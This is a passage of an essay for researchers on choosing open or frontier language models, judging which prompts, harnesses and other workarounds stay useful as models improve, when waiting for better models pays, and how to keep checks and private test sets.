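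Small models make it cheaper to repeat a study. A model needs memory roughly equal to its number of parameters times the bits used to store each one. A typical consumer graphics card has 8 to 12 gigabytes, enough for two to three billion parameters at 32 bits each, or 16 to 24 billion at 4 bits, with some loss of precision. A student with an ordinary desktop computer can therefore check a professor's result. Running the model locally also uses less energy and keeps confidential interviews off a company's servers.

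An "open" model may be only open-weight or fully open, though. Meta's Llama models are open-weight, but Meta hasn't released all the data and code behind them. Fully open models, such as the OLMo series from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, also come with their training text. Researchers can check for leakage by searching that text for the documents in a study.

The reason to use the strongest model is accuracy. *Large language models for economic research*, a 2023 VoxEU column, presented the choice as a trade-off between transparency and predictive success, but suggested that economists might publish only research that uses relatively open models. With the better model and 500 human labels, the researcher in the review example gets a standard error of 0.9 points. Matching that with the weaker first model would take about 2,500 human labels, and with that many labels the model would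 add nothing.

Stoltz and colleagues reply that larger and newer models don't always perform better, and that even a simple search for certain words sometimes beats a language model. They cite other studies for this but report no comparison of their own. Licht and colleagues provide some direct evidence from small models trained on people's judgements of which of two texts was, for instance, more negative. With as few as 1,000 such pairs, a small model could match or beat a model up to about a hundred times its size that had only been given instructions. However, the largest model they tested had 72 billion parameters and came out in 2024, so this doesn't show that a small model would beat Fable 5.2. A researcher who uses 1,000 human judgements for training also needs new ones for validation, because testing a model on its training examples overstates how well it performs.

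An open model can still be wrong. If a frozen model has a five-point bias, an exact replication will reproduce the same wrong number. Like Ludwig and colleagues, Stoltz and colleagues recommend that researchers validate any model on hand-labelled texts from their own project.

Since both groups want a validation sample, a researcher can use it to choose the model. In the review example, someone who only needs to know whether more than half of the reviews are positive can use the small model, since an error of 1.8 points won't change the answer. Someone tracking changes of two points a year needs the stronger model, and should save every label it produces, along with the prompt, the version and the date. Other researchers could then repeat the statistical analysis after the model is no longer available, though not the labelling. If the researcher also labels the same texts with a small open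 model, others could rerun that labelling too.

The debate over scaling matters much less when researchers aren't using the model as a research instrument. If GPT-6 Astra finds a proof or writes a program, other people can check the proof or run the program without access to Astra, even after OpenAI retires it. A mathematician can therefore use the strongest model available.

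## Which workarounds last, and when waiting pays

A researcher who changes models can keep using the same validation sample, but much of their other work on a model doesn't carry over as well. A workaround is a prompt, program or procedure that someone adds because the current model can't do something by itself. If the next model can do it, the workaround becomes useless and may not have been worth the hours spent building it.

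How long such work lasts depends mostly on what it is for.

| What researchers build | Examples | Effect of better models |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes for a missing skill | Elaborate prompts, splitting a task into tiny steps, voting among several answers | They usually lose value and can start to do harm |
| Checks on output | Tests, human review, validation samples | They catch fewer errors, but researchers still need them to know that |
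| Assets independent of the model | Clean data, written standards, test sets | They keep their value or gain some |

One piece of work can belong in two rows. A researcher might split a long job into ten stages because the model loses track, and later keep the stages because they are convenient places to check the work.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known argument against building substitutes is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built human knowledge into their programs, such as how players understand a position or how phonemes make up words. This helped at first, but progress levelled off, and simpler methods that used far more computation overtook these programs. Sutton thinks the researchers were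 wrong to plan as if computing power would stay constant, because much more becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes.

The essay is about people who build AI systems, and its examples span decades. It doesn't matter to a sociologist with a two-year grant if a method reaches its limit in year five. The lesson applies to their workaround only if models overtake it before the project ends, which now happens often.

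### Telling a model to think step by step

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering, was among the most useful tricks of the early 2020s. Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights* summarises tests from 2025 that found much less benefit. Models without built-in reasoning improved modestly on average, but their answers varied more. Reasoning models gained very little and took 20% to 80% longer.

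The same group tested other popular tricks on difficult academic questions. Offering a model a tip or threatening it made no significant difference. Telling it to act as a world-class expert didn't reliably help, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that it sometimes made the results worse. These tricks may never have improved accuracy much, so the step-by-step prompt is the only clear case of a useful trick that became less useful.

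Step-by-step reasoning is still valuable. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen4-Max competition mathematics problems with its reasoning mode switched off. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy by only 2.7 points compared with asking for the final answer alone. But when asked for the answer alone, the model still wrote a long reply to 79% of the questions, usually showing its working. To prevent this, the researchers began the answer for the model and cut off its reply after a few words. Step-by-step prompting scored 16 points higher than this version. So most of the benefit of reasoning remained, but the model no longer had to be asked to do it.

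An old workaround can also lower accuracy. Ariel and colleagues gave 29 smaller models five example school mathematics problems, with answers but no working, before each new question. The examples nearly stopped the models from reasoning without being asked, and accuracy fell by almost six points on average. When the group prevented the models from reasoning both with and without the examples, the examples raised accuracy by about three points.

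Prompts don't become outdated at the same rate for every developer's models. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) had older models write 195 Python functions. Two worked examples in the prompt helped GPT-3.5 solve about 10% more tasks, but helped its successor GPT-4o solve only 3% more. With Alibaba's small Qwen models, the examples hurt the older version and slightly helped the newer one. Some of these differences amount to only two or three functions, so I wouldn't read much into any single number. Examples that included wrong explanations as well as right ones still helped GPT-4o solve about 9% more tasks.

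A prompt will probably last longer if it contains information that the model can't get elsewhere, such as what a project counts as an optimistic newspaper article. A paragraph explaining that will still be useful to a much better model. An instruction like "Think step by step" contains no such information.

### Elaborate harnesses

The same thing has happened to the harnesses that connect models to their tools. Many research groups have built ones that control how an agent searches for a solution, what it remembers, and when it passes work to another agent. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared four published harnesses with a single plain session in which the agent could read and write files and run code. The tasks came from public machine-learning competitions, and every system had the same model, hardware and time.

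With strong models, none of the elaborate harnesses did significantly better than the plain session. With the open-weight model GLM 5.2, the plain session won a medal in 62.5% of competitions and the best elaborate harness in 47.1%. An elaborate harness came out ahead only with a much weaker model, Gemma 4 31B, and that lead was within the margin of error. Letting the model run code, instead of only writing it in a chat, helped more than anything else. Some additions made results worse. Three agents working in parallel and messaging each other won medals in 33% of a smaller set of competitions, compared with 56% for one agent.

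Brilliantov and colleagues may have tuned their own system more carefully than the others, as they acknowledge, but other work on programming points the same way. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), a minimal harness scored 75.5% with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, while the developers' own harnesses scored 73.6% and 69.8%. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), scores with Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness, but with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 only from 73.2% to 77.6%. (The survey lists fewer harnesses for the newer models, which explains some of the narrowing.)

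Harnesses still matter. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) ran seven of them with three models and found large differences in both success and cost. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) improved an agent on two kinds of test with one small change. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that, in one theoretical case, a model can't learn to do by itself what its harness makes it do. A workaround can also be worth keeping because it saves money. Brilliantov and colleagues' plain session cost about $12 per run in model time, six times as much as one of the elaborate harnesses.

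Voting may be an especially short-lived workaround. In *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Patel, Surendira and colleagues, who work for a company that sells agent software, split tasks into tiny steps and have several models vote on each. If each model errs 5% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. But if all five make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 5% of the time. On easy questions, GPT-6.2 Astra repeated nearly all its remaining errors, and models from different companies often failed on the same questions. Researchers should therefore expect voting to help much less than it would if errors were independent.

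### What one engineer kept and dropped

In March 2026, Anthropic described how an engineer's harness for building software changed over three models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it treated as its context limit, so the harness regularly started a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, and the engineer removed the restarts. The harness also made the agent build one feature at a time. Opus 4.6 could work for over two hours without that restriction, so the engineer removed it too.

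Two parts stayed, a planning agent and a separate agent that tested the result. The planner turned a short request into a full specification, because without one the model built something less ambitious. On one run with Opus 4.6, the tester found that the record button in a music program switched on and off but recorded nothing. For easier tasks, the engineer judged that the tester had become an unnecessary expense.

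This is one engineer's experience with one kind of work, but it fits the table above fairly well. The engineer dropped the substitutes first, while the check remained useful on the hardest tasks. Written standards helped from the start. Giving the model explicit criteria for good design improved even its first drafts, before any tester had commented on them.

The planner is an exception because it does something a better model could presumably do itself. Researchers can't tell from a workaround's category alone whether it will last.

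### How long a workaround must last

A workaround that takes B hours to build and saves s hours a month breaks even after B/s months. If it takes 80 hours and saves 20 a month, it must last four months. If it also needs four hours of maintenance a month, it must last five.

Release dates give a rough idea of whether it will. In a table from Epoch AI, OpenAI released five versions from GPT-5.1 in November 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, about one every 40 days. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 came about 62 days apart. Since early 2024, the top model from any developer on Epoch AI's general capability index has typically stayed there for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

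Most releases don't make a given workaround obsolete. If releases come every r months and each one has a chance q of doing so, the workaround lasts r/q months on average. It breaks even when

q = r · s/B

For the 80-hour workaround, the break-even value of q is about one half with Anthropic's release interval and one third with OpenAI's. The workaround is therefore not worth building for someone who thinks the next Opus is more likely than not to remove the need for it. Even at break-even, with releases two months apart and q at one half, the workaround has a 50% chance of becoming obsolete after saving only 40 hours.

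The restarts that Anthropic's engineer dropped would have failed this test, because Opus 4.5 came out eight weeks after Sonnet 4.5. Building one feature at a time was useful with both models. Opus 4.6 came out about 18 weeks after Sonnet 4.5, so a workaround that needed four months of use to justify the work of building it would barely have done so. A workaround that supplies missing information has a much lower q. A program that fetches records from a local archive will stay useful until somebody puts the archive online.

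The estimate can be too high or too low. A researcher who keeps the same open-weight model for a whole project can keep using its workarounds, whatever other developers release. But a workaround stops saving time when the project ends, so the 80-hour one isn't worth building with three months left. Anthropic's pause on general release may also make the next interval longer than the last few.

Better models also make workarounds faster to build. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote harnesses for a weaker one, and the best harness raised the weaker model's score from 0.49 to 0.91, close to the 0.94 of a harness based on human ideas. If a model can write the 80-hour workaround with ten hours of a researcher's help, the workaround only has to last two weeks to be worth building. I think this is the best reason to keep building workarounds, as long as they take little enough work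 that we can throw them away.

### When waiting finishes a project sooner

Waiting for better tools can be faster than starting now. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) worked out when in a half-joking paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They imagined a scientist with a fixed budget who buys one computer and runs one long calculation on it. Because computers doubled in speed every 18 months, a long enough calculation would finish sooner if the scientist waited to buy a faster machine.

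Suppose a project would take N months if begun now, and that speed doubles every d months. After a wait of w months the work itself takes N · 2^(−w/d) months, so the project ends after

T = w + N · 2^(−w/d)

Each extra month of waiting adds a month and shortens the work. At the start, the work shrinks at a rate of N · ln(2)/d months for each month of waiting. Waiting therefore helps only if that rate is more than one, which means

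N > d/ln 2 ≈ 1.44d

If computing speed doubles every 18 months, waiting to start a calculation saves time only if it would take more than 26 months on today's computers. If speed doubles every six months, the threshold is 8.7 months. For a calculation above the threshold, the best wait is 1.44d · ln(N/1.44d) months, where N is the number of months it would take today and d is the doubling time in months. The calculation then takes 1.44d months. In Gottbrath and colleagues' example, a 41-month calculation finishes about three months earlier if the scientist waits a year before starting.

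| Length if begun now | Speed doubles every 18 months | Speed doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Start now | Start now |
| 12 months | Start now | Wait 2.8 months, finish after 11.5 |
| 24 months | Start now | Wait 8.8 months, finish after 17.5 |
| 36 months | Wait 8.5 months, finish after 34.5 | Wait 12.3 months, finish after 21.0 |

Just above the threshold, the gain from waiting is tiny. With a six-month doubling time, someone with a 12-month project would sit idle for nearly three months to finish two weeks early.

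### Why most researchers should start anyway

The rule assumes that the scientist can't change computers halfway through. Someone who uses a model through a company's service usually can change models. If the work speeds up continuously as models improve, a project begun now takes

T = d · log₂(1 + N/1.44d)

months. For the 24-month project with a six-month doubling time, that is 11.5 months, six months sooner than with the best wait. Waiting never helps in this case, because any work done early is work that the later model doesn't have to do. The original rule still applies if a study must use one model from beginning to end, as some measurement projects do.

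Models also don't speed up everything. Suppose 14 of the 24 months go to interviews and archive visits, and a model can speed up only the other ten, which go to labelling and programming. Waiting idly would save about three days. But if the researcher does the interviews and archive visits first, the labelling and programming start after 14 months with a model five times as fast, and take two months instead of ten. The project then takes 16 months without any waiting. Where the order of the work is flexible, it makes sense to leave the parts that models are getting better at until last.

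Nobody knows the right value of d for a research project. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months measures the length of task that models can complete, not how fast they finish a given task. Epoch AI finds that its capability index has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, but index points don't convert into speed either. If the improvement doesn't come, the 24-month project that waited 8.8 months will take almost 33 months in total. *Simulations* (2012), which makes the same calculation for computer simulations, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

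The formula also leaves out grant deadlines, the risk that a rival who starts today will publish first, and what people learn by starting. A historian who begins now may discover in the second week that a third of the scans are unreadable, and can order new ones while the models improve. The formula doesn't help when the current model can't do the work at any speed. The researcher then has to guess when a model will meet the standard, and an average rate of progress is little help in predicting that.

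### Relying on improvement that hasn't come

People who take Mollick's rule seriously can make the opposite mistake and plan as if the next model had already arrived, most easily by removing a check too early.

A check is worth its cost if

(chance of an error) × (share of errors the check catches) × (cost of a missed error) > cost of the check

Suppose an agent updates an economist's dataset every month. Checking the update takes two hours and catches 80% of errors, and a missed error leads to 60 hours of repeated analysis. The check saves time on average as long as the chance of an error is above 2/(0.8 × 60), or about 4%. If a new model cuts that chance from 10% to 5%, the economist has half as many errors to fix but should still check every update. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* similarly distinguishes between work that a person reviews, where moderate reliability may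 be enough, and work that nobody reviews, where a 10% rate of unpredictable failure is unacceptable.

Removing several workarounds at once is risky too. Anthropic's engineer first cut the harness back radically, couldn't match the earlier results, and couldn't tell which missing part caused the drop. Removing one part at a time worked better.

People can also lose the skill that a check depends on. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away an operator's daily practice but still relies on the operator to step in when something unusual happens. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found signs of this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Doctors working without AI found such growths in 28% of colonoscopies before it was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study was observational,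 so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

A research group can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting known errors among the model's labels. If the reviewers catch 15 of 20, they probably miss about a quarter of errors of that kind. It also helps if reviewers label some cases before they see the model's answer, because this keeps them in practice and stops them from simply agreeing with the model.

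The worst form of this mistake is to plan a study that fails unless the gap closes. A historian might need handwritten letters labelled with an error rate below 1% within a two-year grant. If assistants would need eight months to label enough letters by hand, and analysis and writing would take another six, the historian must decide by month ten whether to start hand-labelling. It is safer to choose a question that 2,000 hand-checked letters can answer, so that the historian has a publishable result even if no model meets the standard. The historian can still extend the study to all 40,000 letters if a model meets it by then.

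### Keeping a private test set

Developers' announcements can't tell a researcher when to drop a workaround, because nobody else has tested the model on that project. A small test set can. Building one might go like this:

1. Collect about 60 cases from the project. Include routine ones, rare ones, and some that the current model gets wrong. The routine cases are there to reveal whether a new model has got worse at something.
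2. Write down the right answer to each, and what counts as an acceptable one. Where two experts disagree, record both answers or leave the case out.
3. Keep the set off the internet and out of any service that trains on its users' text, so that later models can't learn the answers.
4. Decide in advance what result would justify a change.
5. When a new model looks worth switching to, run every case several times, with and without the workaround. Reword some of the instructions, since reliability has improved less evenly than accuracy.
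6. Save the answers with the model's version, the date and the reasoning setting.

The comparison should match how the researcher will use the model. Ariel and colleagues worked out what would happen if a team could use step-by-step prompting on only a third of its models. If the team chose those models using tests that forced short answers, but then worked with ordinary requests, it would gain about 13 points less per chosen model on competition mathematics than if it had tested with ordinary requests.

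When a researcher tests a new model with and without a workaround, only the cases where the results differ show whether the workaround still helps. Suppose the results are the same on 50 of 60 cases. If the workaround helps on nine of the other ten and hurts on one, it is very probably still useful, because chance would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time. If it helps on five and hurts on five, the researcher can drop it. Sixty cases could be too few to detect a small benefit, but a small benefit rarely justifies much maintenance.

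Deciding to check less requires stronger evidence. A model that gets all 60 cases right could still have an error rate of 5% on similar cases, since the usual rule is that n successes in a row rule out only error rates above about 3/n. The set also has a higher proportion of hard cases than the project, so the model's error rate on the set doesn't estimate its error rate on the project. A good result on the set justifies trying the model on more of the work, but a random validation sample is needed to determine whether errors are rare enough to check less.

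Researchers can then delegate more work in steps. They might check every case at first, move to a random fifth of cases once several hundred checked cases meet the standard, and return to checking every case if the error rate in that sample rises above an agreed limit. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard also recommends repeating tests at regular intervals, because a service can get worse without an announcement.

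A test set becomes less useful if researchers keep adjusting their prompts until the score rises, because the prompts end up fitting those 60 cases. Setting aside 20 of them for the final decision and replacing a few cases after each round slows this down. The old answers are also worth keeping, because after four or five models researchers can use them to see how fast errors in their own project are falling.
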